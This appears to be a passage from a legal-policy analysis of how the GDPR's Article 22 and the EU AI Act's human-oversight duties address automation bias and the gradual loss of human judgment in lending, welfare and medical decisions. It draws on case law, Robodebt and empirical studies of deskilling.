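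The same recruiter may also be the overseer, so she must oversee software that she uses to do her own job. Baum and Laux warn that she can then lose the critical distance oversight requires. They suggest having someone else review the overall pattern of decisions, or having the system show where the recruiter's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

### A refusal by fixed rules

In the third case, an online lender's software refuses anyone who earns less than €1,500 a month or has an unpaid court judgment. The lender's employees chose both rules, and nobody looks at the applications.

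Article 22 applies in full, so the lender needs an exception and will usually have to provide human review. The lender can easily explain a refusal, for instance by telling an applicant that she earned €40 too little. She could then show the reviewer that her pay will rise next month.

The AI Act does not apply because the software is not an AI system. The Act's definition covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission notes in its draft that not every automated decision-making system falls within the Act. The lender therefore does not need an overseer under the Act, and the applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

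The boundary depends on where the rules come from as well as how simple they look. If a machine-learning program had derived the €1,500 threshold from past loans, the lender would find it harder to argue that people alone had defined the rule.

A lender could avoid the AI Act's oversight duties by replacing a scoring model with cruder rules. Its customers would find the rules easier to understand and contest. But the rules would leave its employees no more room for judgment than the model did. They might leave less, since a high-risk scoring system must have an overseer who can reject a score.

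### A preparatory tool

In the fourth case, a welfare office uses an AI tool that finds the legal provisions and internal guidelines relevant to a benefit claim. A caseworker reads them and decides. Annex III covers AI for assessing eligibility for public benefits, but Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt a system if it is intended only to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
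- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission uses nearly the same tool as an example of a preparatory task, because it provides general information and does not evaluate the claim. The tool would lose the exemption if it recommended an outcome. A tool that scored the claimant's documents, or labelled them "useful" and "less useful", would not qualify as narrowly procedural either. The Commission also treats connected systems as one if together they materially influence a decision, so a provider cannot gain the exemption by splitting a scoring system into parts that look harmless separately.

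Article 6(3) denies the exemption to any Annex III system that profiles people, even if it performs only a preparatory task, and the draft confirms this. Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk, because the system must also fall within a use listed in Annex III. Software that classifies customers for personalised marketing usually does not. Annex III's entry on credit scoring also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Under the draft, this exclusion applies even if a lender later uses the system's output to assess creditworthiness.

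Not every use of personal data is profiling. Sorting people by age or height, for example, does not necessarily involve evaluating them or predicting anything about them. The person profiled can also be the decision-maker. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses AI to find recruitment decisions that deviate from earlier patterns, and the system evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics to do so. Because this is profiling, the exemption is unavailable. An employer that uses AI to check whether its recruiters still think independently could therefore be deploying another high-risk system.

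Once the provider has documented and registered the exemption for the welfare office's tool, none of the duties for high-risk systems apply unless the market surveillance authority reclassifies the tool, so the office need not assign an overseer. The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified the tool to avoid the rules. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because the caseworker makes the decision, but the rest of the GDPR does if the tool processes personal data.

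Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the exemption because it rests on the provider's own assessment and sets no standards for the human who decides. A tool that only supports a decision can still cause automation bias. If the legal search usually lists grounds for refusal first, caseworkers may stop looking for grounds to approve. Article 14's clause on automation bias would not apply, because it covers only high-risk systems. The Commission's narrow reading excludes tools that recommend an outcome from the exemption, but does not address excessive reliance on tools that remain exempt.

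An exempt system can also make automated decisions. Under the draft, software that detects incomplete forms and starts their return to the applicant may be performing a narrow procedural task. Suppose such software wrongly returns a benefit claim without any human involvement, and the claimant loses a month's payment because her corrected form arrives after the deadline. She has a good argument that Article 22 applies, even though the AI Act requires no human oversight of the software.

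### Official guidance on the overlap

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. The EDPB and EDPS said in their opinion on the AI Act amendment that they expected the guidelines in 2026. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* that the Commission would not wait for the legislative negotiations to end and planned to consult the public on a draft within months. In June, Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* that a draft "could come soon" and a final version could follow by the end of the year. Neither the Commission nor the EDPB appears to have published a draft by early December.

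Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, previewed the guidelines at a conference in Dublin. Roccia reports her saying that they would cover topics including transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, and give concrete examples. The guidelines may also let organisations combine the two laws' impact assessments in one document.

Pažereckaitė's non-exhaustive list did not mention human oversight. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, includes oversight in a map of the points where the two laws interact. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, which would be a natural place to explain whether a bank that buys scores is a deployer. For now, the Commission's draft example about credit agencies is the closest thing to an official answer.

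## What cumulative loss of judgment is and what the evidence shows

A welfare office can obey both laws in every case and still, over ten years, turn into a place where people mostly pass on what software has worked out. This would be a **cumulative loss of judgment**: a decline, over many delegated decisions, in how much people in an institution decide for themselves and how well they can. It has three components:

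1. People make fewer of the decisions.
2. People who formally decide have less influence on the outcome. A caseworker has influence if the claimant would have received a different answer had the caseworker judged the claim differently.
3. People become less able to decide without the system.

An office that handles 1,000 benefit claims a month can suffer any one of these without the others. Suppose software decides the 700 simplest claims and caseworkers decide the other 300 without help. The caseworkers make fewer decisions but have full influence over each one, and the harder claims may give them better practice.

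In another office, caseworkers sign all 1,000 decisions but accept whatever the software recommends, because their manager measures how fast they work. When the software fails for a week, they decide claims as well as ever, so they have lost influence over the decisions but not the ability to make them.

In a third office, caseworkers decide every claim and often reject the recommendation, but for years they have read only the software's summaries of medical reports. When they have to read an eighty-page report without a summary, they miss facts they would once have found.

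Any of these losses can occur even while decisions become more accurate. If caseworkers used to decide 90% of claims correctly and the software decides 95% correctly, claimants are better off on average even as the caseworkers' judgment declines. The loss does most harm when the software makes errors that only someone able to judge claims independently would notice, for instance after a change in the law.

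### Fewer decisions made by people

A Swedish trial shows that breast cancer screening can find more cancers with less human work. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading, in which two people examine each mammogram, or to reading supported by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the AI-supported group required 44% less reading work. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which readers may have missed, were no more common with AI.

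An institution can easily count the decisions its people make, but the count is a poor measure of their judgment. The Swedish radiologists may have spent the time they saved on difficult images, which would keep them in practice, or their hospitals may eventually employ fewer of them. The trial's cancer figures also do not show whether radiologists who read far fewer mammograms can still read them as well on their own.

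### How much influence people keep

The override rate can be a misleading measure of a system's influence, as a Polish case shows. Between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, a civil-society publication on digital rights, Polish job centres used software to decide what kinds of help each unemployed person could apply for. An employee interviewed the person at a computer, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8, then placed the person in one of three profiles. An article published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the three profiles held 2%, 65% and 33% of people, and that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile.

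Under such rules, the override rate would be low however well the employees judged people. The rate would also exclude any influence they had during the interview. For example, one interview question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and offered 22 fixed answers. An employee who was unsure which of two answers to choose could affect the profile by picking one, without overriding the software.

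Where employees can disagree freely, a low override rate may mean the system is accurate. Suppose the system makes two mistakes in every 100 recommendations. An employee who corrects both has an override rate of 2%, and so does one who rejects two recommendations at random. To tell the two employees apart, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong.

**Experiments with known errors** solve this problem. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

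All of them were free to disagree, so this is good evidence that people can have authority over a decision but little influence on it. It does not show how often this happens in hospitals, because the researchers planted far more errors than a system in clinical use would make and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

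Training does not necessarily prevent over-reliance. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Those who received advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately. Every participant had taken the course, so the experiment could not show whether it had reduced over-reliance.

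People also over-rely on advice from other people. The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. But one AI system can give the same wrong advice to every caseworker in a country, far more people than a human expert advises.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of these policies assume people can oversee algorithms reliably, and that most research contradicts this assumption. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition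 system to be correct three times as often as they were.

Green also gives the example of American judges, who often detained defendants an algorithm had recommended for release. They often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green concludes that oversight policies create a false sense of security and help to legitimise flawed algorithms. He proposes instead that an agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

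This is a strong argument against relying on human oversight to correct errors, but only part of it concerns a loss of judgment. The London police officers gave the machine too much weight, while the American judges kept their influence and used it badly. But Green also mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues consider the research on human oversight mixed.

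*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They did not simply defer to the AI, but they were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the research centre that ran the project, the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

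An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that the participants "largely ignored AI advice", which could also explain why they followed fair and discriminatory recommendations at the same rate. The result therefore does not establish automation bias. It does show that the professionals failed to distinguish fair recommendations from discriminatory ones, which is a problem for oversight, although their own views still largely determined the outcome. The experiment also covered only one occasion, and a recruiter who distrusts a new system at first may accept its rankings without much thought after months of use.

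People who distrust a system's advice can keep their influence over a decision but make the decision less accurate. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from the model. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or prompted it poorly.

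The same pattern appears in Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of more than a hundred studies, which *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses occurred in decision tasks. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. This does not mean that people did worse with AI than they would have without it, but it gives an institution that cares only about accuracy a reason to reduce its employees' influence, and that reason becomes stronger as the systems improve.

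### Whether people can still decide alone

The best-known evidence of declining ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

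A Norwegian trial did not find such a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
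| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma. The Norwegian figures are for polyps of at least 5 mm. The two countries' levels are therefore not comparable, but the changes within each row are informative.

Timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without forgetting anything. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that continuous exposure to AI made doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

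Workload is another possible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

The 25.3% detection rate with AI also raises doubts, because the doctors had found adenomas more often without AI a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but it would also fit a change in workload or patient mix that lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found that detection declined in procedures without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

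The Norwegian trial had no comparison group that never used AI, so ordinary learning over many months could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed only a few procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with either a modest decline or a small improvement.

AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. However, the study included only six doctors and relied on existing records.

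**Office work** is closer to lending and welfare decisions. *Is AI ruining our skills?*, an article in *Scientific American*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, so software outside the AI Act can also erode skills. But forgetting a routine procedure is less serious than losing the ability to judge a difficult case, and the accountants might have relearned the procedures quickly.

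*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an overview of AI progress, discusses deskilling using aviation research that is closer to judgment. In that research, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The overview also notes that field evidence on AI is thin and that research on earlier technologies mostly points away from deskilling.

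*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports a case from radiation oncology in which weaker influence and declining ability seem to have occurred together. Specialists who planned cancer treatments with AI felt they were becoming less sharp at planning by hand. Some also deferred to the AI when their experience suggested otherwise. These are mainly the specialists' own impressions, which may overstate or understate the effects.

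Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of AI better, but most are short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some online participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. Those participants solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the others.

Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test with the AI's help. In a second experiment, 585 participants first took a test without AI, and the gap shrank to 71% for the group with AI against 77% for the group without it. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints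 or clarifications scored 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect differences between the participants themselves.

The sessions took about 15 minutes, and pay did not depend on correct answers. The result may therefore reflect missed practice or reduced effort. It cannot show that an experienced loan officer loses a skill she has used for twenty years.

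A longer study of students gives similar evidence. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their scores in closed-book exams fell. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so other differences between the students could have contributed.

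### Skills that nobody learns

An institution can lose a skill even if none of its employees forgets it. Suppose a welfare office has ten caseworkers who can all decide complex claims alone. One retires each year, and each replacement learns the job with software that recommends an answer. If the replacements never learn to decide without the software, after ten years nobody in the office can decide a complex claim alone. A study that tested each caseworker before and after the software arrived would find no decline.

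*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this kind of learning with 52 software developers. All had to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used, and half could ask an AI assistant for help. In a later quiz without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that anyone overseeing AI-written code needs. The assistant did not make the developers significantly faster on average.

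How the developers used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns. In three of them, developers stayed mentally involved, for example by asking the assistant to explain its code, and their average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, which included handing over the whole task, the averages were between 24% and 39%. Each pattern covered only a few people, who had not been randomly assigned to it. The developers also took the quiz immediately after the tasks, so the results don't show whether those who learned less would catch up with more experience.

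Skill at one task also differs from general judgment. A doctor looking for adenomas has to notice something that is either there or not. A caseworker may have to decide whether depression excuses a claimant's missed deadline, and two good caseworkers can disagree. None of these studies measured whether people became worse at such decisions, let alone whether an institution did over many years. The evidence for weaker influence is strongest where researchers planted errors, and the evidence for declining ability comes mostly from narrow tasks and short periods.

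Institutions could collect better evidence about themselves. Sánchez proposes that hospitals try tracking both how often clinicians disagree with the system and how well they perform without it. A welfare office could similarly test its caseworkers by giving them twenty old claims a year to decide without software. Before introducing the software, it would have to record how well they did on similar claims, as a baseline for the later results.

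## Whether individual review can prevent the loss

A bank that honours the individual review right every time might seem safe from a cumulative loss of judgment. The argument that it is not has four premises:

1. A review examines one decision.
2. It starts only when the affected person has a reason to ask for it.
3. If it succeeds, it corrects that decision.
4. The loss is a pattern across many decisions.

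If all four are true, the loss could continue even if every review succeeded. Reviews might still slow it. A person decides each review, so enough reviews could keep an institution's staff practised at making decisions. A successful review could also lead the institution to change how it handles other cases.

### A bank with forty loan officers

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year, and its 40 officers judge all of them. It then introduces software that decides every application and refuses 20,000. The bank relies on the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR and gives a proper review to every refused applicant who asks.

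| | Before automation | 1% of refused applicants ask | All refused applicants ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications judged by people | 100,000 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Applications per officer | 2,500 | 5 | 500 |
| Fall in human decisions | – | 99.8% | 80% |

The argument holds even if every refused applicant asks for a review, because each officer would still judge 80% fewer applications than before.

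All of those applications would also have been refused. An officer who sees only refusals can discover that the software is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. If it approves 2,000 people who cannot afford their loans, they are unlikely to ask for a review.

Deciding fewer cases would not necessarily worsen a loan officer's judgment, because she would have more time for each. An officer who works 1,650 hours a year has about 40 minutes for each of 2,500 applications. With 500 reviews, she would have more than three hours for each and might become better at difficult cases. The studies of skill loss mostly cover narrow tasks and do not show how many cases a year a loan officer needs to stay competent.

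But the bank has little reason to pay for three-hour reviews or to keep forty officers. At 40 minutes each, 200 reviews take about 133 hours, so a single officer could meet every request with roughly a month's work.

### Who has a reason to ask

In a bank where people gradually stop judging applications, no particular applicant may be worse off on any particular day. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, calls harm to an interest that everyone shares "societal harm", and separates it from the harm that individuals suffer. Her examples are damage to equality, democracy and the rule of law. She identifies three reasons why individual remedies often fail to address it:

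- People may not notice that an AI system has harmed them, or may be unable to prove it (the *knowledge gap problem*).
- The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge (the *threshold problem*).
- People may accept a practice because they gain from it, which also makes it harder for others to challenge it on their behalf (the *egocentrism problem*).

The third problem is especially relevant to lending. An applicant who gets a loan in three seconds benefits from the same automation that leaves the officers without practice. She therefore has no reason to object, and the consent exception allows her to authorise the automated decision.

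Many decisions also have too little effect on any one person to fall under Article 22. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) observe that some commercial decisions seem trivial individually but are significant in aggregate. They ask whether a decision must be significant for the individual or for society. The wording of Article 22 points to the individual, since the decision must significantly affect the person it concerns. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which examines how EU law deals with errors by language models, criticises this threshold for excluding diffuse social harms.

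For example, a bank could let software decide whether to waive €15 late-payment fees. One fee hardly matters to most customers, so they would usually have no right to a review. But junior officers may have learned from these small decisions how to judge customers' explanations before they handled mortgage applications.

A court could try to widen the right to contest a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) quotes the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who call this right "barely articulated" in the GDPR. A generous court might let an applicant contest both her refusal and the model that produced it. But the right would still concern a decision about her, so she could not use it to demand that officers judge other people's applications.

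### What one file can prove

Suppose the bank instead has its officers confirm every refusal, and an applicant suspects that they simply follow the software. She would have to show automation bias from her own file, the only one she can see. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely be enough to show it.

In an example with invented figures, a careful officer misses four in ten of the software's errors, and an officer with strong automation bias misses nine in ten. An applicant proves that the software was wrong about her and that her officer confirmed the refusal anyway. This outcome is only 2.25 times as likely with the biased officer as with the careful one, so it is weak evidence that her officer was biased.

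An auditor who had ten files with known errors could learn far more than the applicant can from one. A biased officer would be almost 250 times as likely as an unbiased one to miss nine of the ten errors, if all were equally hard to spot. But the applicant cannot obtain the other nine files, because her right of access covers only her own data.

The auditor also has to know which decisions were wrong, and this is hard to establish when people disagree about fairness. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, there is no standard outside the legal process for judging whether a court judgment is correct. Lending has a similar problem, because an applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to show that she would have repaid it.

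Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from the outside that a human really made a decision. That seems too pessimistic where time stamps show that an officer confirmed 300 refusals, spending four seconds on each. But this evidence again comes from many files, which the bank holds. Standardised tests for automation bias might help one day, although psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

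A successful review would not reveal the bias either, because the reviewer only has to decide whether the applicant should get the loan. She can reverse the refusal without asking why an officer first agreed with the software, and that officer may go on confirming its other refusals.

### Successful appeals in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people can win many individual cases without changing the practice behind them. The scheme used automated income checks to demand repayment of welfare benefits. It averaged people's income over time instead of using what they had earned in each fortnight. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could therefore appear to have earned income all year.

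Carney (2026), *Australian Social Services Scandals*, a lecture by a law professor who had heard appeals against the scheme, puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients had steady incomes. The scheme's designers deliberately steered alleged debtors towards a website and away from officials, who might have noticed the mistake.

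People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In more than 400 cases, it was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, according to the Royal Commission findings reported in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Carney ruled five times in 2017 that the method was unlawful. The department did not appeal against his decisions, so the cases never reached the tribunal's second tier, where they would have become public. It continued to use averaging for everyone else.

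To connect individual cases with general practice, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials identify tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior staff, and that the new tribunal publish such decisions. It also recommended that the government consider setting up a body to audit automated decision-making. Carney concludes that Australian law now handles individual social security grievances well but still fails to address systemic harm.

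Robodebt produced false debts under Australian law, so it is not direct evidence about a loss of judgment in the EU. Most organisations may also respond better to losing a case than this department did. But a bank has even less reason to abandon a lawful practice than the department had to abandon an unlawful one. The bank also conducts Article 22 reviews internally and does not have to publish the results.

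### Judgments with wider effects

Court judgments can have wider effects than individual reviews. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government said Robodebt ended in mid-2020 because the Federal Court found it unlawful.

A Dutch case followed a similar course. The tax authority had demanded that parents repay a full year's childcare allowance over minor discrepancies. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the authority appealed and the highest administrative court supported its approach. In October 2019 that court radically changed its interpretation in two judgments, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) of the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law. The judgments applied the principle of proportionality, which mattered for every parent facing the same demand.

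The third premise is therefore too strong if it covers court cases as well as internal reviews. *SCHUFA* also weakens the first two premises. The Court of Justice relied on how banks generally treat low scores, and it held that the prohibition applies even if nobody complains, so a data protection authority can investigate a bank's practice on its own initiative.

A person can also go to court, as OQ did, if the authority refuses to act. SCHUFA argued that a court could check only whether Hesse's commissioner had handled her complaint properly. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed and held that courts can fully review such decisions. It also rejected SCHUFA's objection that the case was pointless because SCHUFA had already erased the disputed score. OQ's complaint thus led to a ruling on credit scoring that applies across the EU.

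Article 22 gives a bank some reason to preserve human judgment, because its prohibition does not apply if the bank's officers really make the decisions. But if an exception applies, the bank can comply more cheaply by automating all 100,000 decisions and providing a month of reviews. Article 22 sets no minimum number of decisions that the bank must leave to people.

The *SCHUFA* ruling, for example, improved people's position against credit agencies, but it did not require banks to return decisions to their loan officers.

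### The GDPR's duties and powers beyond individual rights

The GDPR also imposes duties beyond individual review. Under the principle of accountability in Article 5(2), a controller must be able to show that it processes data lawfully, fairly and accurately. Article 25 requires it to build data protection into its processing from the planning stage. In *SCHUFA*, the Court said that a national law authorising automated decisions must also require measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

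These duties cover all 100,000 applications, including the approvals. The bank might comply by having officers judge 1,000 randomly chosen applications a year without seeing the software's answers. This would reveal both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals, and give the officers regular practice. But the bank could also use a second program to check the first, since neither article requires people to do the checking.

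Impact assessments under Article 35 come closer to addressing the problem. A controller must carry one out before starting any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. This includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions. Article 35 does not require the processing to be "solely" automated, so the duty can apply even if officers make the final decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that these assessments may partly make up for Article 22's focus on individual decisions.

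A thorough assessment for the bank could identify the risk that its officers will stop noticing errors, and the bank would have to review the assessment if that risk changed. But the officers' skills count only as a means of protecting people's rights. If the software made fewer mistakes than the officers, the bank could reasonably conclude that their declining skills posed little risk to applicants.

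The bank also writes the assessment itself and need not publish it. It must consult the data protection authority beforehand only if a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. Article 35 requires controllers to seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate". Under EU environmental law, by contrast, the public takes part in assessing major projects, and Smuha notes that nobody has to show a risk of personal harm to take part.

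Data protection authorities have the strongest powers. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can audit a controller without a complaint, order it to change its processing, and ban the processing temporarily or permanently. In the Dutch childcare case, the national authority examined the tax administration's AI-based system for selecting suspicious claims. In 2020, it found that the system had breached the GDPR and relied on discriminatory data about citizenship. A parent contesting one repayment would have struggled to prove this alone.

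The finding concerned the data the system used, not whether officials still judged claims themselves. An order to change a practice also requires a breach of the GDPR. If the bank has a valid exception, treats applicants fairly and provides proper reviews, the authority cannot order it to employ more loan officers, even if their number has fallen from forty to one.

Representative actions under Article 80 reduce the problems of knowledge and cost. Non-profit organisations can file complaints and bring court cases on behalf of people who authorise them, and member states may let them act without authorisation. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) reports that several organisations have used Article 80 to challenge algorithmic systems. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled in a case that the consumer federation vzbv had brought against Meta. It held that an organisation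 acting without authorisation does not have to identify a specific person whose rights the company has infringed.

An organisation could therefore challenge the bank's treatment of all refused applicants, and it could afford experts whom a single applicant could not. It would still have to allege that the bank's processing infringes people's rights under the GDPR, and none of those rights entitles customers or the public to a bank whose staff can judge loans without software.

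*Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds the same gap in EU rules more generally. It argues that regulators look for individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causes, and so miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. Its main examples are systems that rank and recommend content, but a gradual loss of judgment is equally hard to trace to one incident or breach.

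### The minimum a review requires

The best remaining argument for individual review is that it requires a capable reviewer. A bank that no longer employs anyone able to judge a loan application cannot provide the human intervention Article 22(3) requires. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* suggests that automating a decision at all may be questionable if the decision-maker cannot properly support people who contest it. On this view, every controller that owes people a review must preserve some human judgment.

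The amount of human review depends on how many people request it, not on how many decisions the software makes. A bank that receives 200 requests a year needs only one capable loan officer. She may have learned to judge loans when the bank still had forty officers and read every application. When she retires, the bank will need a successor with comparable experience, but Article 22 of the GDPR does not require banks to give junior staff that experience.

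## Whether provider and deployer duties can prevent the loss

Unlike reviews under Article 22 of the GDPR, the AI Act's oversight duties do not depend on requests. Once they apply, a bank whose software decides 100,000 loan applications a year will need competent people to oversee it even if no applicant ever complains. They will oversee the 80,000 approvals as well as the 20,000 refusals, so they could also discover that the software is too lenient.

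### The case for the duties

The duties bind the provider, which designs the software, and the deployer, which controls staffing, training and workload. Both must act before the software has refused anyone. However, the Act does not make each of them responsible for every cause of automation bias it controls.

The duties also continue for as long as the system is in use. Baum and Laux describe the provider's responsibility as running from the first deployment until the system is retired. The deployer's own rounds of planning, use and inspection take place within that period. From this, one can argue that the Act implies a duty to preserve skills:

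1. Oversight must be effective, and overseers must be competent, for as long as the system is in use.
2. An overseer who can no longer tell a sound output from a faulty one is not competent.
3. Overseers who stop judging cases themselves tend to lose this ability.
4. Providers and deployers must therefore do something to preserve it.

The third premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Bauer makes a stronger claim, that the ability to oversee a system "decays precisely when the system is good". This is plausible, because better software gives reviewers less practice at recognising errors. An officer who checks 2,500 decisions a year by software that is wrong 4% of the time will encounter 100 errors, but only ten if an update cuts the error rate to 0.4%. However, the study Bauer cites is evidence of over-reliance, not of a decline in skill over time. In that study, 40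 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

A bank could dispute the second premise by arguing that an overseer needs to understand the software, not to be good at judging loans. Recital 91 of the AI Act gives this argument some support, because it explains competence mainly in terms of AI literacy, training and authority. But an overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, and she can hardly do that sensibly if she has no idea whether the applicant should get the loan.

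The argument therefore holds, but only for the people who oversee the system. The bank could assign two of its forty officers to oversight and dismiss the others. It would have to keep those two competent and train their successors, which is more than Article 22 of the GDPR expressly requires. A bank that only buys scores from a credit agency might not have even these duties, because it may not be a deployer.

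### Testing five articles

A duty could reliably prevent a cumulative loss of judgment only if it covered many decisions together and all the systems an office uses, required someone to check how skills change over time, and treated lost judgment as a harm. Besides the three articles on human oversight and impact assessment, two other articles of the AI Act might meet some of these conditions.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must take measures until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable, and revise its analysis as it learns more. When it chooses measures, it must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have.

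The firm that sells the loan software could therefore foresee that officers will stop reading files. It could make the software hide its answer in one application out of fifty until an officer has decided, giving the bank's officers 2,000 applications a year to practise on. But Article 9(3) limits the provider's duty to risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. That duty does not cover the bank's decision to keep only two officers.

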